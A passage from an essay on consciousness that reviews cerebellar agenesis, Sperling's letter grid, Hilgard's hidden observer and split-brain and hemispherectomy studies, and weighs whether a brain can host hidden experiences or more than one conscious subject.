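People who lose part or nearly all of their cerebellum walk unsteadily and slur their speech, but according to Tononi and Koch they do not complain that they have become less conscious. Some people are born without a cerebellum, and all the well-studied cases involved problems with both movement and cognition, such as late walking and delayed language. Fiez and Stoodley call the popular story that these people can be entirely unimpaired a "neuromyth". *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients*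 (2016) describes a 61-year-old man with severe cognitive impairment and a 26-year-old woman with mild impairment, each with only a small remnant of a cerebellum.

These cases show that a person can be conscious with almost no cerebellum, but not that the person's experience is the same as it would have been with one. *Neuropsychology of Consciousness* points out that conscious thinking has been studied in people with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, but that no comparable studies of cerebellar patients are known.

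The cases also provide almost no evidence about hidden qualia, for the same reason that a person's denials provide no evidence about a circuit that cannot influence what the person says. A stroke that destroyed the cerebellum would end any hidden experiences it had, but the person would not report losing anything because they never knew about those experiences.

Arguments from the cerebellum's organisation are more relevant because they do not depend on what patients say. Integrated information theory, one of the two theories in the 2025 adversarial test, ties consciousness to how far a system works as a whole. *An information integration theory of consciousness* explains that distant patches of the cerebellum hardly interact, so the cerebellum probably doesn't form one large integrated system. But it may form many small ones, each with a low but nonzero level of integration. *Carving Nature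 at Its Joints* quotes a 2023 statement of the theory that allows for small separate entities in the cerebellum, and objects that the cortex is too widely connected for them to be truly separate. The theory may therefore allow for experience in parts of the cerebellum, even though it explains why the cerebellum adds little to the person's experience.

### Seeing more than one can report

Block argues that people experience more than they can access, which philosophers call *overflow*. Much of the debate concerns Sperling's letter grid. When Sperling asked his subjects for all twelve letters, they reported about 4.5. When a tone indicated which row to report, they reported about 3.3 of its four letters. The tone came after the grid had vanished, so they must have briefly retained about 3.3 letters from every row, or roughly ten of the twelve. Block thinks they experienced the particular shapes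 of nearly all the letters but could access only four or five.

The main alternative is that the subjects experienced the grid as full of letters without experiencing each letter's shape. On this view, their visual systems stored the details unconsciously, and the tone led them to attend to one row, whose letters then became conscious. This would also explain why people feel that they saw the whole grid, since they did see that there was a letter in every position. Sperling measured how much information the subjects retained, which doesn't show how much of it they experienced.

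Defenders of overflow add that this brief storage seems to depend on signals looping between visual areas, which researchers associate with conscious perception. Kozuch thinks that people interpret these experiments largely according to the theory they already hold. Even if Block is right, the experiences of the letters would not be hidden qualia, because the subjects could have reported whichever row the tone indicated.

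Some brain injuries come closer to providing an example of undetected experience. In *visual extinction*, a patient fails to notice an object on the left when another appears on the right at the same time. Kozuch describes studies in which faces that such patients did not acknowledge still produced considerable activity in a brain area that some researchers consider the basis of conscious face perception. In a related condition, a patient may not notice flames on the left side of a drawing of a house, yet prefer to live in a house that is not on fire. Block suggests that these patients may experience what they ignore but be unable to access it. Other researchers say that the patients process what they ignore without experiencing it, and the brain activity is compatible with both views.

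### The hidden observer

In the 1970s, the psychologist Ernest Hilgard and his colleagues at Stanford obtained two conflicting reports of pain from the same person. The master's thesis *The Dissociation of Consciousness* (Bitter, 2010) describes the experiments. Hilgard's team hypnotised volunteers, suggested that they would feel no pain, and put one of their arms in ice-cold water. Most of the volunteers looked relaxed and said that they felt little or no pain. The experimenters then used special techniques to question a supposed hidden part of the person, which reported pain at levels close to those reported by relaxed people who were not under hypnosis. Hilgard called the source of these reports the *hidden observer*.

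The effect is uncommon. According to Bitter, only 10 to 15 per cent of people are highly hypnotisable, and about 40 per cent of those show it, which works out at 4 to 6 per cent of the population.

Critics think that the experimenters created the hidden observer by suggesting it. In 1980, Spanos and Hewitt told one group of hypnotised participants that their hidden part would be more aware of what was happening, and told another that it would be less aware. Both groups' reports matched what they had heard. If hidden observers report pain that was already there, this change of wording should not have reversed the result.

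Bitter replies that the new wording may have changed the experience itself, or that participants may have gone along with a suggestion that made no sense to them. He also argues that the participants were not faking, because people who only pretend to be hypnotised behave differently. In one study that put little pressure on participants to produce a hidden observer, none of the pretenders produced one, while hypnotised participants did at the usual rate. In another, 89 per cent of hypnotised participants passed a lie-detection test based on skin conductance when experimenters asked for honest reports, compared with 35 per cent of pretenders.

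This is fairly good evidence that the participants were sincere, but suggestion can also produce sincere reports of things that did not happen. Hidden observers could also describe the location, duration and intensity of pain even when experimenters varied the stimulus, which is harder for critics to explain. The brain had therefore recorded these details, but this does not show that anything felt the pain at the time. Hilgard himself proposed that the information might enter memory without ever being conscious.

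### Attempts to rule hidden qualia out

Higher-order theorists think that hidden qualia are impossible. A felt quality must make a difference to what it is like to be someone, and on their view nothing can do that if the person is in no way aware of it. One such theorist, Peter Carruthers, has written about "unconscious experiences", but he holds that these contribute nothing to what it is like to be us, so they are not hidden qualia. Kozuch doubts that either side has an argument that does not assume its own conclusion. Shiller's arguments do not refute higher-order theories, since he assumes that qualia are independent of beliefs about them. He concludes that we should give up at least one of three ideas: that qualia are real, that they are distinct from our beliefs about them, and that we can always detect them through introspection.

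Someone who accepts both of Shiller's assumptions might still think they can tell that they have no hidden qualia. Chalmers once proposed that simply having an experience can justify a belief about it, because we are intimately acquainted with our experiences. If this applies to every true belief about our own qualia, anyone who has no hidden qualia is justified in believing that they have none.

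Shiller objects that this would justify beliefs that are plainly unjustified. A person might have exactly sixteen constant qualia, and believe this only because they like the number sixteen. The belief would be true, but having the qualia would not justify it. He illustrates a similar point, from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, with a grid of grey dots. Someone who glances at the grid is not justified in believing that it contains no dot of a particular shade, even if it contains none, until they have looked through the dots.

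Other philosophers have proposed that the person must also attend to the experience, but nobody can attend to the absence of something that introspection could never reach. Sosa proposes that the belief must come from a reliable introspective mechanism. Shiller answers that if evolution happened to give us a correct belief that we have no hidden qualia, the belief would be reliable only by accident, which would not justify it. In a later version of Chalmers's view, the most secure beliefs about experience contain the very experience they are about, but a belief that an experience is absent has no such experience to contain. A complete list of the qualia we can detect doesn't help either, because there could be others that we can't detect.

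These replies succeed against attempts to rule out hidden qualia by introspection, but one can still doubt hidden qualia for other reasons, such as simplicity or a theory that ties experience to access. Shiller thinks simplicity is usually a weak consideration. However, even a modest preference for simpler theories would lower the starting probabilities in his argument from the five kinds, and its conclusion is very sensitive to those probabilities.

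### Whose experiences they would be

If the cerebellum produces an experience that the person cannot detect, that experience could belong to the person or to the cerebellum. Shiller holds that hidden qualia are the person's own and are part of what it is like to be that person. Open Philanthropy's notes describe this as a stronger claim than the idea that the brain contains several conscious subjects. They compare it to people's belief that their whole visual field is in colour, although the eye does not sample colour at the edges. The comparison shows that people can be wrong about their own experience, but in the colour case they probably overestimate what it contains rather than miss part of it.

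A hidden ache can be the person's own only if something other than access connects it to the rest of what they feel. The obvious candidate is phenomenal unity, which would mean that there is something it is like to have the ache together with, say, the sight of a book, even though the person could never report or think about the two together. Bayne and Chalmers argue that experiences can be unified without being jointly accessible, citing Sperling's grid of letters as an example. The example gives only limited support to the view that a hidden ache could be unified with the person's other experiences, because Sperling's subjects could access each row separately, whereas no one can access a hidden ache at all.

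The ache can belong to a part of the brain only if there is nothing it is like to have it together with the person's experiences. In that case, by Gottlieb and Fischer's rule, the brain hosts a second subject, which need not have thoughts or any sense of itself. Anyone who gives this answer must reject the presumption of one subject per brain and explain why the part's experience stays separate from the person's even though the part and the person constantly exchange information.

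Thomas Nagel, discussing split-brain patients, also considered whether some conscious states belong to an organism without being part of any mind. According to Bitter, however, an experience must be like something for someone. These views are closer than they seem if a subject is just a bundle of unified experiences, because an isolated experience would then count as a subject with only one experience.

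Whether hidden qualia belong to the person or to a separate subject could depend on the kind of qualia. Qualia static would come from the same circuits as ordinary experience, so it is natural to count it as the person's own. In the deepest sleep, there may be no other experience for a sleep quale to be separate from. The cerebellum is a better candidate for a separate subject because it is organised so differently from the cortex.

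A person cannot decide between these answers by introspection, because they cannot check whether an experience they detect and one they don't are felt together. The answer would still matter to someone who lost their cerebellum in a stroke. If the cerebellum's experiences were the person's own, they would have lost part of their conscious life without knowing it. If the experiences belonged to the cerebellum itself, another subject would have ceased to exist, but the person would have lost none of their own experiences.

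## One mind or two after split-brain surgery

A hemisphere may be able to answer questions about what it feels, whereas the cerebellum cannot. After surgeons cut the corpus callosum, a patient sometimes gives one answer in speech, which usually depends on the left hemisphere, and another with the left hand, which the right hemisphere mostly controls. According to many textbooks, this shows that such a patient has two conscious subjects. Experiments published since 2017 have challenged that conclusion, but tests on a new group of patients have restored some support for it.

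### The operation and the classic experiments

When drugs fail to control epileptic seizures, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to keep the seizures from spreading through it from one hemisphere to the other. Some operations also cut smaller bundles between the hemispheres, such as the anterior commissure, but deeper brain structures stay connected. *A little history goes a long way* reports that these patients seemed ordinary after they recovered, which led the brain researcher Roger Sperry to wonder what the corpus callosum was for. He cut it in cats and monkeys, which also seemed ordinary, and then designed tasks that gave visual information to only one hemisphere.

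Researchers can do the same in people without further surgery. The right hemisphere receives what a person sees to the left of the point they are looking at, and the left hemisphere receives what they see to the right. Touch and fine control of the hands cross over in the same way. The patient looks at a central point while the experimenter flashes a picture to one side, too briefly for the eyes to move towards it.

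Suppose the picture shows a spoon. If it appears on the right, the patient says "spoon" and can point to a spoon with the right hand. If it appears on the left, the patient says there was nothing there, but the left hand picks out a spoon from several objects. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers who disagree about what such results mean, describes a patient called Joe who saw the word "Texas" on the left. His left hand drew a cowboy hat, and his spoken comments showed no understanding of why.

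Other experiments flash a different word to each side of the visual field. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient, JW, whose left hand drew a bow and arrow after "bow" had gone to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other. The drawing looked as if the two words had combined, but when "hot" appeared on the left and "dog" on the right, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, never a hot dog. Patients in this situation say they saw only "dog", according to *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025).

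In one experiment, Joe played a guessing game with himself. The experimenters flashed a digit on the left, Joe guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower. He eventually said the right digit. De Haan and colleagues point out that a single subject might know the digit, have trouble saying it, and use the guesses to find the word, even though the game looks like one between two subjects.

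Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients mostly behave like anyone else and report feeling unchanged. De Haan and colleagues think a conscious right hemisphere would probably have made itself known somehow. But the patients' behavior and reports are weak evidence against a second subject. When patients can move their eyes, both hemispheres receive information about the whole scene, and both share a body and a past, so two subjects would usually want the same things. Researchers also have not systematically observed these patients in daily life.

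### Results that do not fit the classic picture

If each hemisphere were a separate subject with its own means of responding, a patient's accuracy should depend on the combination of where an item appears and how the patient responds. Patients should respond well to items on the left with the left hand, but badly with the right hand or speech. Yair Pinto and colleagues looked for this pattern in two patients and reported in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017) that they did not find it.

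The patients in *Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023) did five kinds of task: detecting an item, locating it, matching its orientation, labelling it and matching it to a picture. An eye-tracker checked that they kept looking at the centre. They could report the presence and location of items anywhere in the visual field, and they recognised orientation and identity well above chance. Answering with the left hand, the right hand or in speech made no difference. This was also true when the patients were highly confident, which Pinto's team took as a sign that they had consciously seen the item.

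The patients' performance still depended on which side an item appeared on. One patient matched pictures better on the left and chose verbal labels better on the right, whichever way he responded. Both patients failed when comparing an item on the left with one on the right. Their perception therefore seemed divided, although their control of speech and both hands did not.

Earlier studies had found exceptions to the classic pattern. De Haan and colleagues describe patients who could tell whether two tilted lines, one on each side, would meet if extended, and whether two dots flashed one after the other seemed to move. Most patients cannot compare shapes or objects across the midline, but some can. Every patient tested has been able to detect and locate every visual stimulus that researchers have tried. De Haan and colleagues suggest that patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may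 have meant that they couldn't identify or name what was there.

The 2023 study looked more closely at one patient, DDC. Two shapes appeared together for 0.12 seconds, and he said whether they were the same and how sure he was. He did well when both shapes were on one side and no better than chance when they were on opposite sides. Yet he was highly confident on 52 per cent of the opposite-side trials, compared with 21 per cent of the same-side trials, and he said the opposite-side ones were easier.

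In a second experiment, DDC saw a square or a circle and then, after a pause, either an X or a question mark. He was supposed to choose an X if he saw an X, and report the earlier shape if he saw a question mark. He got 80.8 per cent right when the two items appeared on opposite sides and 74.2 per cent right when they appeared on the same side. Pinto and colleagues conclude that automatic comparison between the hemispheres fails after the operation but deliberate, step-by-step combination still works.

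The result is less impressive than it first looks. DDC could ignore the first shape on X trials, so he had to combine information only on the question-mark trials. On those he got 68.7 per cent right across sides and 58.7 per cent within a side. Someone who recognised the question mark but didn't know which shape came before it would get half of these right by guessing. Some information probably crossed between DDC's hemispheres, but choosing between a square and a circle required very little of it.

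### How an answer could reach the other hemisphere

There are three main ways to explain these results without supposing that a single subject saw both sides. They could all operate together.

First, information might travel through the connections surgeons leave intact. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes, receives visual information from both hemispheres and sends information back to both. Volz and colleagues think this route could carry the rough location of an item on the left, which would let a patient say where it had appeared.

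Second, a hemisphere may have some control over the hand on its own side. If the right hemisphere can move the right arm well enough to point, a correct response with the right hand doesn't show that the left hemisphere knew the answer. Volz and colleagues use this to explain how JW drew both a fire and a dog with the same hand. Pinto and colleagues reply that there is very little evidence that same-side control is precise enough for pointing. De Haan and colleagues consider the matter unsettled. Same-side control cannot explain correct spoken answers about items on the left.

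The third explanation is *cross-cueing*, in which one hemisphere causes a small movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, and the other hemisphere uses it as a clue. Volz and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Gazzaniga and Hillyard of two patients who could say which of two numbers had appeared on the left. They answered 200 to 300 milliseconds more slowly than when the number appeared on the right. One patient, LB, could also name any number from 2 to 9, but took steadily longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out".

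LB's method matters because Pinto and colleagues argue that cues carry too little information, probably no more than one bit, to explain what their patients did. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, while picking one number out of eight takes three bits. But a single signal can pick out one of eight numbers if it comes at the right moment in a count. The timing supplies the extra information, so the patient needs longer to answer. It is unclear whether LB's signal travelled through a tiny muscle movement or through deeper parts of the brain.

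Reaction times should therefore help to settle the dispute. When patients in the 2017 study pointed to where an item had been, they were about as fast with either hand. Pinto's team thinks cross-cueing would have slowed one hand. Volz and colleagues answer that the patients had practised for many years, and that same-side control could also explain the equal speeds. They also note that the study did not report reaction times for the experiments with spoken answers, where LB's method would be easiest to detect.

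The two sides even describe the 2017 results differently. Volz and colleagues say the patient could report an item's location but not its identity when the answer had to come from the other hemisphere, as they would expect if cues carry only simple information. According to the study's summary, recognition of identity was well above chance for every kind of response.

Pinto and colleagues also doubt that patients would develop elaborate cues, since they can simply move their eyes in daily life. Volz and colleagues think that avoiding a sudden obstacle while walking or driving would give patients enough reason to develop them. If years of practice can make cues invisible and almost instantaneous, researchers cannot rule them out by observing ordinary behaviour. They would have to record eye movements, muscle activity and brain activity during the task, as Volz and colleagues recommend.

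A complete account of how information crosses between the hemispheres would not settle whether a split-brain patient has one mind or two, because two people can share information by talking, and one person can fail to put together information they have. The number of subjects depends on whether the experiences from the two sides are phenomenally unified.

### The German patients

Bekir and colleagues, a group that includes the split-brain research pioneer Michael Gazzaniga, recently tested four new patients at an epilepsy centre in Bielefeld. In three of them, NR, TJ and LJ, surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. In the fourth, BT, they had left about a centimetre of the *splenium*, its rear end, to avoid complications.

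The patients, who all relied on the left hemisphere for speech, counted fingers that the experimenter held up to one side and named objects that they felt with one hand. In another test, the experimenter touched one of the patient's fingers, and the patient showed where with either the same hand or the other one. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Task | BT (partial cut) | NR | TJ | LJ |
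|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Counting fingers on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Locating a touch with the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Locating a touch with the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Naming an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
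| Naming an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

TJ's results are the clearest. She located every touch when she answered with the hand that had felt it, and almost none when she answered with the other. When the experimenter put an object in her left hand, she insisted she felt nothing there, so the test ended after one attempt. She failed to arrange coloured blocks into a simple square with her right hand and blamed her eyesight, but her left hand then copied most of the patterns quickly.

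The other results are less certain, because the researchers ran few trials and stopped some tests early to spare the patients. NR named three of five objects in his left hand. Bekir and colleagues count this as a failure because it was not significantly better than chance, but five trials are too few to show that no information crossed. They also note that they should have let patients answer the finger-counting task with the left hand, to confirm that the problem was in speaking, not seeing.

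Bekir and colleagues conclude that their patients with complete cuts showed no unified control, and they suspect that cross-cueing explains Pinto's results. Michael Miller, another member of the group, reports in an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026) that some of the patients also did a version of Pinto's 2017 task with eye-tracking and again showed no sign of unified control. This result challenges Pinto more directly than the bedside tests do, but the abstract gives no figures.

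The difference between DDC and the German patients may be due to how long after surgery they were tested. Bekir and colleagues tested the patients with complete cuts between six months and about three years after surgery, but the patients in the 2017 study had lived with their divided brains for many years. Differences between the tests may also matter. A surviving connection that only DDC has is an unlikely reason, because his surgeons removed the whole corpus callosum and most of the anterior commissure, whereas all the German patients kept the anterior commissure.

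BT, the patient who most surprised the researchers, performed like someone with an intact corpus callosum on every test. They had expected the remaining fibres to carry visual information but not touch or language. Santander, Bekir and colleagues also scanned patients' brains to measure how closely activity in the two hemispheres rose and fell together (*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, *PNAS*, 2025). Complete cuts caused widespread disruption, but patients with partial cuts kept the usual coordination across the brain, even with only a centimetre of splenium left.

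Matching activity on this kind of scan doesn't show that the hemispheres are communicating, let alone that they support a single experience. In a poster presented to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2024), the same project reported that activity in visual areas on the two sides still seemed to match after a complete cut when patients had their eyes open, but not when they were closed. Both hemispheres were probably responding to the same light.

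BT's results also don't show how many subjects his brain contained just after the operation, because the researchers first tested him almost six years later, when his brain had had time to reorganise. Other patients with only the splenium intact have had trouble with some tasks within months of surgery. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), the university's announcement of the *PNAS* paper, claims in its headline that minimal connections can "unify consciousness". The researchers measured behaviour and brain activity, so the claim about consciousness needs further argument.

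In the 2026 abstracts, Christof Koch applies integrated information theory, which he supports, to split-brain surgery. According to the theory, consciousness belongs to whichever system has the greatest power to affect itself as a whole. As a surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, the two hemispheres together lose some of this power. At some point, cutting a few more fibres leaves the pair with less of it than either hemisphere has alone, and one mind suddenly becomes two. Koch thinks that BT has one mind and the patients with complete cuts have two.

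The German results are consistent with this, but they only weakly support a sudden split. The researchers did not observe patients at successive stages of cutting. Also, if a few fibres can carry most of the information a patient needs, many theories would predict normal behaviour until few fibres remain.

### Nagel's five options

The philosopher Thomas Nagel set out the possible interpretations in *Brain Bisection and the Unity of Consciousness* (1971):

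1. The patient has one mind, based in the left hemisphere, and the right hemisphere works without consciousness.
2. The patient has one mind, based in the left hemisphere, and the right hemisphere produces isolated conscious states that belong to no mind.
3. The patient has two minds, one of which can speak.
4. The patient has one mind, with contents from both hemispheres that are oddly disconnected.
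5. The patient has one mind in ordinary life and two during the experiments.

Nagel rejects all five. He thinks the right hemisphere does too much for the first option to be plausible. It can follow instructions, recognise objects and guide the hand to them, and we would not call a person who could do these things an automaton just because they could not speak. He rejects the second option because the right hemisphere's abilities work together too well for its conscious states to be isolated fragments. If its states are conscious at all, they seem to belong to a mind.

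Nagel argues against the third option by pointing to how well the patient's behaviour fits together in daily life. He rejects the fourth because, he says, we cannot make sense of one mind having two experiences at the same moment without being able to compare them. The fifth implies that a second mind appears when an experimenter flashes a picture and vanishes afterwards, even though the brain's connections have not changed. Nagel concludes that these patients do not have any whole number of minds.

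Some of these objections are stronger than others. Blindsight gives the first option some support, because patients with blindsight also deny seeing what they respond to. Volz and colleagues reply that the right hemisphere can match pictures to words and to related objects, and can hold items in memory for later comparison, which goes well beyond most blindsight. They find it hard to believe that it could do all this without consciousness. Their argument depends partly on how closely these abilities resemble the ones people use when they report being conscious.

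Nagel's reasons for rejecting the third and fourth options are easier to challenge. We might expect two minds that shared a body and a life to cooperate, and two experiences might be unified even if nobody could compare them. The main positions since Nagel either develop one of these replies or replace the fifth option with a single mind that depends on different hemispheres at different times.

### Two minds in one person

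The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues that split-brain patients have two minds, each with its own experiences and its own capacity to act for reasons, but she denies that they are two people. In most people, she argues, a belief and a desire can combine directly to produce a decision. After a complete cut, many states in the left hemisphere can affect those in the right only indirectly, much as two people affect each other. For example, one hemisphere moves a hand and the other receives visual information about the movement.

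In her view, personhood depends instead on how the minds understand themselves and how other people treat the patient. Neither mind thinks of itself as one of a pair. Each regards the whole body as its own and takes its life to be the patient's life. Other people also treat the patient as one individual, so the patient can still be one person, even if made up of two minds.

This view explains the classic results well. Joe's speech showed no understanding of the cowboy hat because the mind that spoke had not seen the word, and TJ could locate a touch only with the hand that felt it. The view also explains why patients feel unchanged, since neither mind would notice the other.

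Experiments in which patients outperform people with intact brains provide further support. Volz and colleagues describe a 1985 study by Holtzman and Gazzaniga in which split-brain patients could remember two sequences of visual patterns at once, one on each side, and match either to a later sequence. People with intact brains could not remember both. In a 1994 study by Luck and others, patients searched for a target among other items about twice as fast when the items were divided between the two sides. Dividing the items did not help people with intact brains. After the operation, the hemispheres evidently did some of the work independently.

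But processes can work independently without being conscious. De Haan and colleagues point out that many unconscious processes run side by side in a healthy brain. When people track several moving objects, each hemisphere follows those in the opposite half of the visual field, and nobody takes this to show that they have two minds. Volz and colleagues answer that the comparison groups in the 1985 and 1994 studies showed no such independence. This shows that the operation affected performance on those tasks, but not that it did so by changing the number of conscious subjects.

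DDC's case is harder to explain on Schechter's view. If his left hemisphere had a mind of its own that received nothing from the left side of the visual field, his spoken answers about items there should have been poor. She can reply that information crossed through deeper structures or through cues, and that one mind merely informed the other. This reply is less convincing the more detail crosses and the faster it does so, because the claim that there are two minds depends on the distinction between direct and indirect interaction. A defender would then have to say how much direct interaction two minds can have before they become one.

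### One stream that switches

In *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008), the philosopher Tim Bayne proposed that a split-brain patient has only one stream of consciousness, which moves between the hemispheres. When the left hemisphere supports it, the patient is conscious of items on the right and can describe them. When attention shifts, the right hemisphere takes over. On this view, everything the patient experiences at any given moment is unified.

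In 1972, Levy, Trevarthen and Sperry showed split-brain patients faces made from the left half of one person's face and the right half of another's. When patients had to give a verbal label, they usually went by the half on the right. When they had to pick a matching face, they usually went by the half on the left. De Haan and colleagues note that it didn't matter which hand they used. The task seemed to determine which hemisphere controlled the response. If there were two conscious subjects, each seeing a different face, we might expect them to compete more often.

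Patients' electrical brain responses are also consistent with a single mind. Kutas and others measured the P300, a wave of brain activity that may reflect conscious processing of a target. The wave was smaller when targets appeared on both sides at once, as if the two hemispheres were sharing a limited resource. But that resource might be attention or general arousal, which deeper brain structures could supply to two separate minds.

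Bayne's proposal explains the results of the 1985 and 1994 studies less well. If a patient has one stream of consciousness like other people, it is unclear why the patient can remember or search through more than they can. Bayne could say that the stream switches quickly between hemispheres, or that one hemisphere does its share unconsciously. Either reply might be true, but both make the proposal harder to test. On the second reply, it is also unclear why the same kind of performance should count as conscious when one hemisphere works alone but unconscious when the other is busy too.

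DDC's confident mistakes are a further difficulty. He felt surer about shapes on opposite sides than about shapes on the same side, although a stream based in one hemisphere should have contained only one of the two shapes on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues themselves suggest that his brain may have filled in the missing half of the scene. If so, his confidence shows only that he thought he saw both shapes.

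### Divided perception in a single agent

Pinto, de Haan and Lamme argue in *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017) that the operation splits perception but leaves one conscious agent. The agent experiences both sides and controls the whole body, but cannot put the two sides together as other people do. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync, where the viewer hears and sees everything but has trouble fitting it together.

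In the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), Pinto says that the patients' hemispheres can exchange perhaps one bit per second. He infers that a brain can produce a single conscious agent without large amounts of information passing between its parts. If he is right, this counts against integrated information theory, which implies that a complete cut leaves two subjects. It probably also counts against global workspace theory, because each hemisphere has its own frontal areas from which to broadcast information.

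The 2017 results support this view directly. The view predicts that an item's position can affect how well a patient perceives it, but not whether the patient can report it with either hand or by speaking. It also explains why patients see items on both sides but can't compare them. But it explains the cases of Joe and TJ poorly. A single agent who felt the object in TJ's left hand should have been able to say that something was there, and the agent who drew Joe's hat should have had some idea why. Pinto can reply that such results depend on the task or the patient, but the German patients make it harder to treat such findings as rare exceptions.

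Even if a split-brain patient acts as a single agent, that doesn't establish that the patient is a single subject of experience. The 2017 experiments show, at most, that one system can use information from both sides to control speech and both hands. Two subjects might achieve this by coordinating well. The confidence ratings don't rule this out, because each rating concerns only one item. If a patient is sure of having seen a circle on the left in one trial and a square on the right in another, that doesn't show that any subject experiences seeing both together.

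### Unified experience with divided access

De Haan and colleagues describe another way to keep a single consciousness. It draws on Lamme's view that people can have experiences that they cannot report, and the argument goes like this:

1. A person can experience two things together without being able to report or compare them.
2. The operation prevents information in one hemisphere from reaching some of the systems that produce reports and comparisons in the other.
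3. So the failures that follow the operation do not show that the patient's experiences are no longer unified.

Sperling's letter grid supports the first premise, at least for those who accept Block's reading of it. On this view, the patient who was shown "hot" and "dog" saw both words together. The word "hot" could guide the left hand, "dog" could guide speech, and no system could combine the two into the idea of a hot dog.

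The access view and Pinto's view predict different behavior. If a single agent controls everything and has information from both sides, patients should be able to report items on the left in speech, but if access is divided, they may be completely unable to do so even when the left hand responds correctly. TJ's denial that she felt anything is therefore much less of a problem for the access view. DDC's correct spoken answers don't refute it either, since some information may still cross between the hemispheres.

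The argument shows only that unity could survive the operation and gives no reason to think it does. Patients' reports of feeling unchanged don't provide one, because the left hemisphere produces them and could do so even if it supported a subject of its own. The comparison with Sperling's subjects is also imperfect, because they could report whichever row he asked for, while TJ could not name or even acknowledge the object in her left hand.

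Critics can add that each hemisphere seems to have its own memory, goals during a task and means of responding, and that it is hard to say what more two subjects would require. A defender can answer that these are facts about access, and that two access systems might still share one experience. De Haan and colleagues also mention intermediate possibilities, including partial unity and a single subject who feels detached from some of their own actions.

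### Separating two streams from one that switches

De Haan and colleagues propose asking a patient to choose freely among four options and to signal the choice by imagining a different thing for each option. A scanner could then read the choice from both hemispheres at once, without the patient having to speak or use their hands. If the hemispheres chose independently and picked each option equally often, they would agree about a quarter of the time. Much more frequent agreement would suggest a single decision, although two hemispheres with the same history might also favour the same options. Independent choices would count against a unified mind.

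This test would be less useful against Bayne's view if it didn't show that both choices happened at the same time. A single stream of consciousness that switches between hemispheres could produce one choice in the left and another in the right a moment later. A better test would give each hemisphere a demanding task at the same moment, with items that disappear before the stream could switch sides. The tasks would have to require consciousness of the items.

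For example, suppose that each task has four possible answers and that each hemisphere is right 90 per cent of the time when it works alone. If there are two independent streams, both answers should be right on about 81 per cent of the double trials (0.9 × 0.9). If there is a single stream, on one side only, that side's answer would be right 90 per cent of the time and the other side's would be a guess, right 25 per cent of the time. Both answers would then be right on only about 22 per cent of trials (0.9 × 0.25).

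A result near 81 per cent would be strong evidence against switching, while one near 22 per cent would be weaker evidence for it, because two conscious subjects might share a single supply of attention from deeper in the brain. The 1985 and 1994 studies already suggest that the hemispheres work simultaneously, but the researchers did not show that the tasks required consciousness.

Brain responses might help test whether split-brain patients have a single stream of consciousness that can be in only one hemisphere at a time. De Haan and colleagues describe a test in which people repeatedly hear three high tones followed by a low one. The low tone produces a brain response called the P300 even in people whose consciousness is reduced. If a group then ends with a fourth high tone instead, the break in the larger pattern produces a P300 only when consciousness is unimpaired. Researchers could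 look for a visual equivalent and show each hemisphere a different pattern. If both hemispheres responded to breaks in their own larger patterns at the same moment, a single stream of this kind would not explain the result.

All of these results are compatible with the view that experience stays unified while access breaks down. The two hemispheres might make independent choices, do separate tasks and show separate signs of consciousness while a single subject experienced it all but could not connect the two sides. Tests that measure only what each hemisphere can do or report would not distinguish one subject from two.

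## Whether each hemisphere is conscious in an intact brain

Split-brain patients keep two working hemispheres, and some information may still pass between them, so it is hard to tell what either hemisphere could do alone. In other operations, surgeons remove or completely disconnect one hemisphere, so whatever the patient says or does afterwards depends on the other. If one hemisphere is enough for consciousness, each hemisphere of a healthy brain might already be conscious.

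### Life with one hemisphere

Surgeons have performed these operations since the late 1920s, mostly to stop severe seizures that begin in one damaged hemisphere. An anatomical *hemispherectomy* removes the hemisphere, while a *hemispherotomy* cuts its connections to the rest of the brain but leaves it in the skull with its blood supply. Blackmon's *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions* (2016) reports that some patients later finish college and hold regular jobs. Discover's *How Does the Brain Work With Half of it Removed?* describes six adults who had hemispherectomies as children and now have intact language skills, although other patients have lasting problems with sensation, movement or speech.

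*Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) lists the test results of people who had a hemispherotomy in Bonn. Twenty-two of them had IQ scores, which ranged from 47 to 102 with a median of 77. Surgeons disconnected one woman's left hemisphere when she was nine, and she later had a verbal IQ of 90, even though most people rely on the left hemisphere for language.

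These patients show that either hemisphere can support a conscious person. They are weaker evidence about healthy brains, because many of them had brain damage from birth or early childhood, which gave the remaining hemisphere years to take over work the other would normally do.

The *Wada test* leaves no time for that. Before epilepsy surgery, doctors inject a barbiturate into the carotid artery on one side of the neck, which puts much of that hemisphere to sleep for a few minutes. Meanwhile, the patient does language and memory tasks to show what the other hemisphere can do. When the drug wears off, the doctors repeat the test on the other side. During the test, patients show some impairment but give the normal signs of being conscious.

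However, the injection usually spares part of the hemisphere. Blackmon points out that the drug normally reaches only two of the three main arteries that supply the hemisphere. The third mainly supplies the back, which includes the primary visual cortex, so what the patient sees during the test might still depend partly on the drugged side. Doctors only rarely anaesthetise an entire hemisphere this way.

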